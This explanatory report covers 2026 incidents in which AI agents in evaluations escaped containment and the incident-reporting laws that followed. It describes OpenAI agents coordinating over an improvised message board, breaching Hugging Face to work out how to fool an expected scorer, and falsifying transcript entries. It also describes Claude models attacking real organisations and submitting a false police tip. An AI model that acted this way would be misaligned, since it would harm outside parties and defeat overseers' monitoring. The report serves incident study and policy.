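According to OpenAI, the agents ran commands on 41 of the workers that process Hugging Face's datasets, gained administrator-level access to parts of its infrastructure and downloaded four private code repositories. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions in two and a half days.

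### Two months of warnings

The earliest sign in OpenAI's account dates from May 8. During training, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using documents it couldn't open because OpenAI had blocked its internet access, though OpenAI had not meant to make the task impossible. The agent tried to break into an internal service that supplied software packages. It failed but left a file there. Four days later, another agent that lacked a file it needed used the same service to post a note: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found the notes and added their own, and the service became a message board. By May 26, agents had used information from the board to reach the internet. An internal team noticed some of this around then, but agents were still leaving each other messages a month later.

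On June 27, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious scanning inside its research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using the package service as a message board. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. Agents had gained administrator access to the service the day before, and they used it for another week, until their heavy traffic took the service down on July 4.

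This time OpenAI took the service offline. It blocked the route the agents had used, switched to a fresh copy of the service and reported the flaw to the software's developer. Tests resumed on July 7. Within about a day, agents had built a new message board in the replacement, and by July 10 they had found working Hugging Face credentials.

OpenAI had confirmed the flaw it repaired, whereas AECL had only suspected a faulty switch after the Therac-25 overdose in Hamilton. But the repair did not change the agents' behaviour, and they found another flaw. OpenAI's report says that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or see its significance, although responders had seen it in June. The warning had failed to reach the people who most needed it, as had happened before the crash of TWA Flight 514. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some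 early signals could have led to an earlier response.

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion before OpenAI did and announced it on July 16. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On July 19, OpenAI received an alert about a separate incident, in which agents were attacking OpenAI's own systems. While investigating, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. On July 20 they contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials after the intrusion. OpenAI told the public on July 21.

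OpenAI began shutting down ExploitGym on July 20, and on July 25 it stopped all training and use of the research model. Its longer-term plan has four parts:

- limit agents' network access more strictly and test the research infrastructure regularly for weaknesses;
- monitor the models' written reasoning;
- change training and audit models for misbehaviour;
- centralise the response to incidents.

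The last of these most directly addresses the June 27 decision. Better isolation might have contained the agents, but the staff already had enough information that day to stop the run.

### Six days at OpenAI

Wijk and colleagues agreed the terms of their inquiry with OpenAI on July 29. They planned to spend two days on site, but OpenAI invited them back twice, and they spent six days there in total. They had agreed to examine the period from June 26 to July 13, though virtually all of their data came from July 7 or later. They received about 1.2 million entries from the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work, including the agents' unedited reasoning. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of GPT-5.6 Sol for the analysis, which they value at roughly $400,000.

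Wijk and colleagues found from the transcripts that the agents were mainly trying to learn how OpenAI scored the test. The Decoder had earlier reported that they were trying to steal the test's solutions, which was also many people's first impression.

ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of its targets are impossible to exploit in the way the task requires. Agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and within hours they had worked out how to produce the correct answers without solving the tasks. But they had concluded from the benchmark's paper that a scorer would read their transcripts and reject improperly obtained answers. They attacked Hugging Face partly to find out how to fool that scorer. OpenAI was not using such a scorer, so the agents could have received full marks by submitting the answers they already had.

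About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. In their reasoning, they acknowledged that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but they expected it to help the group. Some ran experiments to collect information for the others, even though doing so would probably make them fail their own tasks. The research model accounted for about 95 percent of the agents involved.

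The reason the attack slowed is less clear. Early on July 12, a large share of the agents, including those coordinating the attack, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think some external process shut them down unexpectedly. Activity had already fallen a long way by the time Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on July 13.

The categories in Ezell and colleagues' framework fit the incident quite well, but the outside investigators could examine some causes much better than others.

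| Type of cause | Evidence | Did the outside inquiry examine it? |
|---|---|---|
| System | OpenAI trained the research model to persist and to work with other agents, at a time when agents in training had an unintended message board and internet access | No, training was out of scope |
| Contextual | Many tasks were impossible, and agents that were supposed to be isolated shared a service | Yes, mainly through transcripts and messages |
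| Cognitive | Agents wrongly expected a scorer to read their transcripts | Yes, through their written reasoning |

The unexamined cause may be the most important. If training had rewarded agents that got help from the first message board, the research model might have learned to look for another one. Impossible tasks would then have triggered an existing habit, and removing those tasks would not remove it.

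### Records that the agents had falsified

Flight recorders and machine logs are useful to investigators partly because the machine doesn't try to falsify them. Some of OpenAI's agents did tamper with their records. They developed a way to make a transcript show one command while they ran another, so as to get past the scorer they expected. At least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent of those that Wijk and colleagues examined, contain false entries of this kind. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST".

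All of the false entries the investigators found were small tests like this one and easy to recognise, but they can't rule out subtler ones. The method did leave traces, because the transcripts recorded the actions the agents needed to set it up. The agents also showed little interest in altering their written reasoning, where they discussed the tampering openly. In a short summary of the full report, Greenblatt (2026) adds that the agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people.

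As in METR's 44 earlier cases, Wijk and colleagues saw no agent succeed in deleting its records. But even a complete transcript is weaker evidence if some of its entries may be false. They could check some of the records against each other. For example, they picked 100 messages at random, looked for the action that had posted each one, and concluded that they had records of a little over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the message board.

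Three people could not read all this material because many transcripts were millions of tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that language models process). They left much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. It made mistakes that they took some time to catch, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They never caught it lying, but they aren't confident they would have noticed. They are therefore less sure of their conclusions than they would be about a simpler incident.

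### Who set the terms?

A sceptic could object that OpenAI decided the inquiry's scope. OpenAI defined the period it covered and could remove any non-public information from the published report. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the quality of its own investigation and the changes it planned. OpenAI also added a question about whether the benchmark had contributed to the misbehaviour. The question was reasonable, and the answer was yes, but it draws attention away from the model and towards the benchmark.

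The terms gave Wijk and colleagues no mandate to judge the decision to let the June run continue, whereas the NTSB could criticise the FAA for leaving a known problem unresolved before the crash of Flight 514. Most of what the public knows about the earlier warnings comes from OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues also did not check the claims in OpenAI's report, which they hadn't seen before it came out.

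The choice of data mattered too. For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, found by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators didn't receive the 1,196 transcripts from a simple search for agents that had used the message board until their third visit. They expanded and revised their report considerably after each return visit, so a two-day investigation would have produced a much weaker report.

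OpenAI could censor the report, but it does not seem to have done so very heavily. The investigators say that it removed some context about how it had trained and used the research model, to protect intellectual property, and that they disclose any other removal important to their conclusions. They call the exercise an excellent precedent. That may be right for a first attempt, but this kind of inquiry depends on a company's invitation, and a company is unlikely to offer one when it has the most to hide.

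### METR's proposal

METR described a fuller kind of inquiry soon after OpenAI's disclosure in July. According to The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to routinely log incidents of agent misbehaviour and investigate the most serious ones in depth. Independent researchers would lead those investigations or at least review them closely.

Investigators would first establish the extent of the misbehaviour, which safeguards were active, and whether agents deceived people, worked together, or would have done something worse in other circumstances. They would then look for the behaviour's origin in training and assess whether the company's planned remedies would address it.

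For a full investigation, researchers would need to interview staff, read complete transcripts and run the models themselves to see whether the behaviour recurs in similar situations. They would also search the training data for earlier examples. In the most thorough investigations, the developer would remove part of the training data to see whether the behaviour changed. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, but suggests that a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner.

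The investigators in the Hugging Face inquiry had interviews and transcripts, but they could not search the training data or run the research model, which OpenAI said was unavailable even to its own researchers. They could therefore describe the agents' behaviour and stated reasons in detail, but could not test what had caused them.

### Anthropic searches its own logs

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check whether its own models had done anything similar. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding with the company that built the tests.

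The models differed in how they reacted to evidence that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that they were real in all four of its runs, but never stopped because of it. Claude Mythos 5 considered the possibility but convinced itself otherwise, partly because it took the systems' 2026 date as a sign that somebody had staged them. A research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real.

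In July Anthropic considered these incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of *alignment*, meaning that it thought the models' aims and conduct were largely what it had intended. By September it called the models' actions misaligned, though narrow in scope. When Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that Mythos 5 was not in a simulation, the model acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm but still took offensive actions. The investigators at OpenAI could not run this kind of experiment on the research model.

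Anthropic's first search had also missed a fourth intrusion, from January. Its staff found it in August, before METR published anything, because assembling transcripts for METR's outside review led them to a further set of tests with internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, of which Claude reviewed 9.2 million more closely. The wider search found no other case as serious.

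The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar problem when it tested Mythos 5 with internet access deliberately switched on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unauthorised actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. Unusually, the total number of runs is known, so we can calculate a rate of 21 percent. This rate applies only to this model, without its usual safeguards, on this type of task.

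### A false tip and twenty visa forms

On October 9, Anthropic disclosed a less serious group of failures. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four types:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server;
- submitting sensitive forms on real websites;
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee;
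- using link-shortening services to avoid limits in a tool.

Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local agencies in the United States. Anthropic says that the cases had "minimal real-world impact".

In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page was about an unsolved homicide and had a form for sending tips to the police. The model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description in the area", although the page contained no description, and submitted the form. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) explains that Anthropic had forbidden the model to log in, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms. The police system flagged the tip as spam, and nobody passed it on for investigation.

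Anthropic's agents also submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a live State Department website. Cross (2026) reports in *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* that they did so after practice versions of the site had failed to load. Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* that the department had processed none of the applications.

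The visa forms and the Hugging Face intrusion both began with agents that could not do their task as intended and had access to something real, though the two cases would probably appear under quite different headings in a database. The same was true of two of the intrusions that Anthropic disclosed in July, in which Claude could not reach its fictional target and attacked a real organisation instead. The May case, in which an agent could not reach spreadsheet documents, also fits this pattern. The false tip does not, because nothing had blocked the model's task. If blocked tasks are a common cause, a developer could look for them before a test begins, whatever kind of harm it expects.

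The October disclosures are much harder to check than the Hugging Face reports. Anthropic withheld the organisations' names and some details, partly because the organisations asked it to and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Readers therefore have to rely mostly on Anthropic's judgement that the effects were small.

### How long did the failures go unnoticed?

| Failure | When it happened | When the responsible company found it | Delay |
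|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face intrusion | From July 11 | July 20 | 9 days |
| Anthropic's first three disclosed intrusions | From April | July 24 | About three months for the earliest |
| Anthropic's fourth disclosed intrusion | January | August | At least six months |
| False police tip | July 18 | September 28 | 72 days |
| Visa applications | One in May, 19 in August | By October 10 | Less than six months |

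The date of the tip's discovery comes from Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), and the visa application dates come from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026).

Notification was usually much faster than detection. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection. Anthropic tried to contact the three organisations covered by its July report three days after identifying the incidents, but could not reach one of them at first. It published its account of the false tip 11 days after discovering the tip, and said it had already notified each agency involved. Philadelphia's police nevertheless called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". The White House's new Super Intelligence Force (US agencies now write "super intelligence", or SI, where others write AI) responded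 to the disclosures by demanding that companies notify affected parties.

Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal tests until it could confirm that its monitoring would "reliably catch behaviors like these". Monitoring matters because victims often can't raise the alarm. Hugging Face noticed its intruder, but the two organisations that Anthropic first reached had not noticed theirs, and the police had no reason to suspect that an item in their spam came from an AI company. Nobody could have entered these failures in a database until Anthropic searched its logs.

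## Which AI failures must be reported, and why do many stay hidden?

OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their agents' intrusions themselves, though apparently no American law required them to. Since January 2026, California has required frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, to report "critical safety incidents". But at a state hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said that the attack on Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

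### What the laws require

The European Union's AI Act contains two reporting duties. One covers *high-risk* systems, such as software that screens job applicants or identifies people for the police. The other covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10^25 computing operations. California, New York and Illinois place their duties on frontier developers. *California SB 53* (2025) sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's.

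| | EU: high-risk systems | EU: general-purpose models with systemic risk | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act; Illinois: SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | The system's provider | The model's provider | Any frontier developer | Frontier developers (in New York, those with over $500 million in yearly revenue) |
| Trigger | A "serious incident": death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment | Same as for high-risk systems | A "critical safety incident", of four kinds | Same as in California |
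| Deadline | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for disrupted infrastructure or a widespread breach | "Without undue delay" | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours in New York |
| Recipient | National authorities | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Office of Emergency Services | State authorities |
| Publicity | Confidential as a rule | Confidential as a rule | Closed to public-records requests; yearly anonymised summary from 2027 | Reports go to the state, not the public |
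| Applies from | December 2, 2027; August 2, 2028, for AI built into regulated products | August 2, 2025 | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |

The New York deadline and starting date come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). From 2028, Illinois will also require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

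Europe's high-risk duty was originally due to start on August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it, and in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on the later dates. They left the duty for general-purpose models in place, but the Commission could not fine companies for breaking it until August 2, 2026, three weeks after the attack on Hugging Face.

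"Without undue delay" is vague, so a voluntary code of practice sets firmer deadlines for general-purpose models. Signatories, including OpenAI and Anthropic, agree to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach within five, a death within ten and other serious harm within fifteen.

KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* points out that reporting a failure to a government doesn't make it public. California's yearly summary will combine the reports and leave out the companies' names. Because so few companies train models this large, the state may have to keep the summary very general so that readers can't guess which company it describes.

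In both California and the EU, the reporting deadline runs from the day the company learns of the incident, so a company that doesn't search its logs may never have to report anything. Anthropic took at least six months to find the earliest of its intrusions. If that intrusion had been reportable in California, Anthropic could have met the deadline by reporting it within 15 days of finding it in August.

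### Did the Hugging Face attack qualify?

SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk comes true, with more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or over $1 billion in property damage;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
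- a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk", unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

OpenAI clearly lost control of its agents, but nobody was hurt. The statute's definition of catastrophic risk covers cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control. The attack resembled those risks but was far too small to meet the definition.

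The remaining trigger is deception. In July, Arnold and Llerena (2026) went through its wording phrase by phrase in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* and doubted that the attack met all of it. At the time, the public did not know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. In late August, the outside investigators reported that some agents had falsified their transcripts to get past a scorer they expected, which looks a lot like deceiving a developer to defeat its monitoring. Snow had testified before this finding became public.

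SB 53's exclusion for evaluations applies only to the deception trigger, and only if the test was "designed to elicit this behavior". KQED's article describes the law more broadly, as excluding the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but OpenAI's test was supposed to measure hacking within a closed environment. Arnold and Llerena likewise thought the attack arguably fell outside the exclusion.

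The hardest phrase to satisfy is "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena point out that an attack with limited financial damage and no injuries falls far short of a disaster that kills 50 people. But about 700 agents worked together to attack a company without being instructed to, and some of them falsified their records. Agents willing to do this are arguably more likely to cause a disaster later. Snow's answer was defensible in early August but is harder to defend now.

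The emergency office also told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to cover every hack involving an AI company. That would be a good reason not to report an ordinary hack of OpenAI's servers, but it is a weaker one here because OpenAI's own models carried out the attack.

New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident in the same words, so a similar attack in 2027 would raise the same doubts there.

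OpenAI did notify EU authorities, according to GovAI's September 2026 policy brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. Reporting under the AI Act depends on whether a failure "directly or indirectly" led to one of the listed harms. Copying a company's private code might count as serious harm to its property, though this isn't obvious. The code of practice fits the case better because it treats cyberattacks as a type of serious breach. Companies sometimes notify authorities out of caution, so OpenAI's notice doesn't prove that the Act required it.

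### Why near misses fall outside

None of these laws covers near misses well. The EU's definition requires actual harm, as do three of California's four triggers. The fourth, deception, could cover a near miss, but only if the company can already show that its model was deceptive and that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased. Arnold and Llerena object that a company often can't know either without an investigation, and that incident reports are supposed to produce this information.

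A broader trigger might have given officials a warning before the attack on Hugging Face. On June 27, OpenAI's responders learned that its agents were using an internal service as a message board. If SB 53 had required a report, it would have been due within 15 days, by July 12, a day after the attack began. New York's 72-hour deadline would have fallen on June 30, eleven days before the attack. Even then, a report would have helped only if an official had understood its importance and persuaded OpenAI to stop, because SB 53 doesn't give the emergency office the power to halt a test.

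State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024, after critics had described the dangers it addressed as science fiction. SB 1047 did cover autonomous behaviour that no user had requested, but only if it demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, and lawyers could have disputed that wording too. The bill's requirement for annual outside audits might have mattered more.

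*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) explains that SB 53 was meant to solve a dilemma. If legislators act before they understand a new technology, they may entrench bad rules, but if they wait, people may get hurt. SB 53 was supposed to produce the evidence for better rules later. Its triggers are too narrow for that purpose, because legislators got their most useful evidence of 2026 from companies that weren't clearly obliged to provide it.

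### Plans in California and Washington

California may soon change which AI incidents companies must report. On September 18, Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend how to make companies report "a range of loss-of-control incidents" (Kuang, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, 2026). The agencies' recommendations include broader incident reporting, independent testing and a state power to order a shutdown in an emergency (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, has asked the state to strengthen SB 53 (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*).

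None of this is law yet. On December 1, Newsom said four lawmakers had drafted bills and he would issue an order the following week so that agencies could prepare for them. *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI* (Wolffe, 2026) reports that the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, who has promised "full incident reporting", will probably decide whether to call a special session.

Members of the U.S. Congress introduced H.R. 9333 in mid-June. According to McGregor, the founder of the AI Incident Database, the bill would define many terms, including hazards, failures, misuse and security incidents, and lay out a path to federal incident reporting, beginning with voluntary measures.

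The White House has moved faster, though with less legal force. In October its Super Intelligence Force told developers to disclose incidents immediately. The task force then formally adopted its charter (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*) and began work on a 120-day timetable (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). It put Emil Michael, a senior official in the Department of War, in charge of designing a process for companies to report breaches, hacks and other incidents (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). Companies may well heed a demand from the White House, but they still need to know what to report, to whom and by when.

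The day after that meeting, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the National Security Agency and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published voluntary federal guidance with a much broader trigger than California's. It defines a *control incident* as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's controls. An incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company, so the definition includes events that would be near misses in this report. The message board of June 27 would almost certainly qualify.

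The guidance has a separate term, *control near-miss*, for an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. The agent's failed attempt to break into OpenAI's package service in May is a good example. When an outsider tricks an agent, the agent is following somebody's instructions, so an attack like the emailed one on Microsoft 365 Copilot would normally be a cybersecurity matter instead.

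The federal guidance could become binding through California law. SB 53 allows the state's emergency office to accept a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of state reporting rules if it is at least as strict. A company that chose this option and then failed to follow the federal document would be breaking California law.

### The fear of lawsuits

Companies know far more about their failures than journalists or officials do, but they have good reasons to keep quiet. In June 2026, McGregor argued that the main reason is liability. An injured person has to prove harm to win damages, and an honest internal report of what went wrong, who knew about it and why nobody prevented it could provide much of the proof. In an American lawsuit, the other side can demand to see such reports, so companies have a reason not to write them.

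The legal risk has been rising. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, and about two thousand similar lawsuits were waiting on the result. Character.AI, a chatbot company, settled a case over a teenager's suicide, and OpenAI faces a growing number of product liability suits. McGregor sees these cases as a sign that courts increasingly treat software as a product that can be defective.

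Many companies record bug reports, user complaints and flaws in their models, which McGregor calls "incident analogues". Engineers can use these records to fix problems without describing them as harms. But if an outsider asked for a list of AI incidents, the company might truthfully say it had none.

Liability can't be the whole explanation. OpenAI and Anthropic published embarrassing accounts of their agents' intrusions even though these accounts might help somebody sue. The victims were mostly organisations with small losses, so the legal risk may have been lower than in a case involving a death. It is also hard to know how much the companies held back. According to Mission Local, Reuters in September linked OpenAI to an undisclosed incident in May in which agents hijacked a German website.

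Disclosing information can also put a company at a disadvantage. Arnold and Llerena note that, under a voluntary system, companies that share information attract more scrutiny than those that don't. When KQED covered the Hugging Face attack in July, only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed that their models had escaped containment. Meta disclosed a case soon afterwards. The other developers may have contained their models better, not looked for escapes, or chosen not to disclose them.

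### McGregor's way around the problem

McGregor advises companies to have their engineers collect incidents internally and their lawyers help turn those incidents into new engineering requirements without creating unnecessary legal risk. If an AI tutor gave a pupil dangerous medical advice, for example, the engineers might receive a requirement that the tutor recognise certain symptoms and refer the pupil to a doctor, along with a test to check that it does. They could then improve the product without circulating a document that assigns blame for what happened.

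This would probably be better than having no record. But without the history behind the requirement, an engineer who later finds the test inconvenient won't know that a child was hurt, and may remove it. Lawyers might also use the arrangement to hide embarrassing facts. In American law, a company can generally keep its lawyers' confidential advice from the other side in a lawsuit, but it can't make the underlying facts secret by telling them to a lawyer. Companies and plaintiffs would no doubt argue about what counts as advice and what counts as fact.

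McGregor recommends that governments start with AI security incidents, such as an attacker tricking an agent into leaking data. Officials already collect software vulnerabilities in shared lists, and companies and the public see the benefit. Collecting evidence of harmful products is politically harder. The Consumer Product Safety Commission fought for its authority to publish data on hazards, and that authority is still contested. McGregor hopes that governments can build expertise on security and later extend it to other failures.

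The drawback is that many people AI has already harmed would have to wait. A wrongful arrest after a facial-recognition match is not a security incident, and neither is a coding agent deleting a company's database. If security reporting worked well, legislators might also feel they had dealt with the problem. McGregor's order makes sense as a judgement about what governments can achieve, but not as a ranking of which failures matter most.

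### Seven recommendations from GovAI

GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, takes a more demanding approach. Its September brief recommends that governments:

1. require companies to report near misses;
2. include failures during training, testing and internal use;
3. require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses;
4. require more reliable ways to trace an agent to whoever is running it;
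5. specify which data frontier developers must preserve;
6. try out *safe harbours*, which give some legal protection to companies that report early and candidly;
7. require developers to plan fixes, check that they make them, and pass the lessons on to the rest of the industry.

The attack on Hugging Face illustrates most of these. The agents were taking an internal test, so a law that covered only released products would not have applied to them. Hugging Face announced the intrusion before anyone had told it whose agents were responsible, and better tracing might have shortened the delay. OpenAI notified the authorities in the EU, but GovAI also criticises the EU's system because the AI Act doesn't require an independent investigation or ensure that other developers learn what went wrong.

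The objections to mandatory near-miss reports are mostly practical. METR's staff found over 100 cheating solutions in their tests of AI agents, and a large developer would presumably find many more. If each one required a separate report within 72 hours, a small state office could not read them all, and companies might be tempted to monitor their models less closely. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration rejected near-miss reports for driverless cars partly because of the extra work.

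To reduce the burden of reporting, Arnold and Llerena suggest that companies could report most events periodically, in combined and anonymised form. For an urgent incident, they could send a short notice first and a full account after dealing with the danger. The duty to report should not depend on a company's own risk assessment unless the law sets minimum requirements for that assessment. Otherwise, the company could avoid reporting by assessing less.

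Somebody would still have to decide which events are close enough to harm to report. The FDA's rule on medical device malfunctions is one possible template, but it leaves the manufacturer to judge which malfunctions would be likely to cause harm if they happened again. A frontier developer might do better with a clearer reporting trigger, such as an agent gaining access to a computer its operator had tried to keep it out of.

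### Confidentiality

Confidential reporting protects trade secrets and avoids publishing details that could help someone repeat an attack. It may also encourage candour, as it has among pilots who report their mistakes to NASA. Wei and Heim distinguish between reporting systems run by regulators and those run by agencies that don't regulate the industry. A company may speak more freely to an agency that can't punish it, though such an agency also can't make the company fix the problem.

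A confidential report helps other companies only if somebody passes on the lesson. SB 53 lets California's emergency office forward incident reports to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but it does not list other AI developers as recipients. One company might therefore report a dangerous flaw in its test environment while another, unaware of the report, runs its tests with the same flaw.

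Large developers must also send the emergency office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of AI. These summaries might contain early signs of trouble that don't meet the threshold for an incident report, but the forwarding provision doesn't mention the summaries. Arnold and Llerena find such restrictions hard to justify, since the federal government is much better equipped than a state to handle threats to national security.

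Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes a private agreement among frontier companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities relevant to national security and public safety. It is unclear how the companies use the agreement in practice, and it leaves out everyone who hasn't joined.

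Secrecy also limits public scrutiny, even when the right officials receive the report. After the Hugging Face attack, academics, sceptics and employees of rival companies examined the published facts and asked questions that OpenAI had not answered. Arnold and Llerena consider this public discussion invaluable. Giving investigators a full account and the public a short, sanitised one would preserve some of the benefit of such discussion.

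### Legal protection

Confidentiality alone may not reassure a company's lawyers. SB 53 exempts incident reports from public-records requests, but its reporting provisions don't bar courts from using the reports as evidence. A company could therefore have to write an account of its failure that a plaintiff might later obtain.

A safe harbour would reduce this risk. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, a proposal from 2024, recommends protecting companies from liability that arises from taking part in a reporting system. For voluntary schemes, it also suggests a sort of bond that developers would pay up front and get back in stages as long as they participated in good faith. *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, published by Emergent, which sells AI software, reports that the Super Intelligence Force has urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for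 companies that report critical incidents. If this is accurate, such limits would protect companies from some official penalties but not necessarily from lawsuits by people who were hurt.

That distinction matters because the public loses some deterrence when a regulator gives up a fine, but an injured person may lose compensation when a legislature blocks a lawsuit. A broad safe harbour could also reward carelessness if it let a company run a dangerous test, report the result promptly and owe no compensation to the people it harmed.

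Pilots who report to NASA receive immunity, except for accidents and crimes, so aviation's protections are narrower than people sometimes imply when they compare it with AI. In American lawsuits for damages, the parties cannot use the National Transportation Safety Board's own accident reports as evidence, but they can generally use its investigators' factual reports. A similar rule for AI could keep a company's candid analysis of its mistakes out of court while leaving the logs, messages and test results available. Engineers would still fear liability, but they would have less reason to avoid writing the analysis.

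### Independent investigators

Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a policy group, praised the outside investigators' report on the Hugging Face attack but told Mission Local that it barely touched on "OpenAI's organizational failures", which were largely outside its agreed scope. Members of Congress asked OpenAI for key records, with little success. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, has since announced an investigation. Under a mandatory system, investigators would have access whether or not the company invited them.

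Someone would have to pay the investigators and protect the company's secrets. Investigators chosen and paid by the company might be reluctant to criticise it, while a government that employed them would have to compete with AI companies for a small number of experts. California took a first step in 2026, when Governor Newsom signed two laws. SB 813 creates a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems, and AB 1405 sets up a public register of AI auditors with standards for their independence. But someone who is good at checking whether a company follows its safety rules may be poor at finding out why a particular test went wrong.

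Failures can also stay hidden for technical reasons. Matias and Zhang (2026) argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that some training methods can reward models for misleading testers and investigators, and that science has no reliable way to minimise this. The false transcript entries at OpenAI make this concern credible. Even investigators independent of the company could be misled by records that its AI agents had falsified, which is a further reason to specify in advance which logs a developer must keep and protect.

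### Failures far from the frontier

Matias and Zhang also think that laws aimed at frontier developers miss many dangers. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto demonstrated that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that adapted as it spread. Anyone can download such a model, and its original developer may never learn what it did. A limit based on the computing power used in training is also a poor guide to how dangerous a particular agent is, because a small model with access to a company's bank account may be more dangerous than a large one that can only answer questions.

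They would base reporting duties on how independently a system acts, where people use it and which tools it has. The duties would also cover companies that adapt a model, build it into a product or deploy that product. Matias and Zhang were responding to New York's RAISE Act, which they believe gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting. They want the state to make reporting cheaper and to require strong standards for conflicts of interest.

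Most of the repeated failures in public databases would fall outside the state laws. Neither Replit's deletion of a customer's database nor a lawyer's invented citations killed anyone, and police facial-recognition software is not a frontier model. From December 2027 at the earliest, the EU's reporting duty for high-risk systems could cover a wrongful arrest if the failure led to a breach of fundamental-rights law. The police force would also have to inform the software's provider and the authorities.

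A wider duty would bring in many small companies with no safety team or legal department. They might not recognise a reportable failure, and a long form could be a significant burden. It would be reasonable to ask less of them than of OpenAI, perhaps a short report only when their system has harmed someone or taken an unauthorised action with serious consequences.

### What injured people need

A company's records may be the only way for someone harmed by its AI system to find out what happened. A woman jailed after a false facial-recognition match can prove that she was somewhere else, but she can't find out on her own why the software matched her or what warnings its maker gave the police. The first Therac-25 patients were in a similar position, since the manufacturer insisted that its machine could not have burned them.

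Lawsuits later helped make the Therac-25's history public. Fear of lawsuits may discourage a company from keeping candid records, but without lawsuits the public might never see the records it does keep. This is the strongest objection to a safe harbour that would seal everything a company reported.

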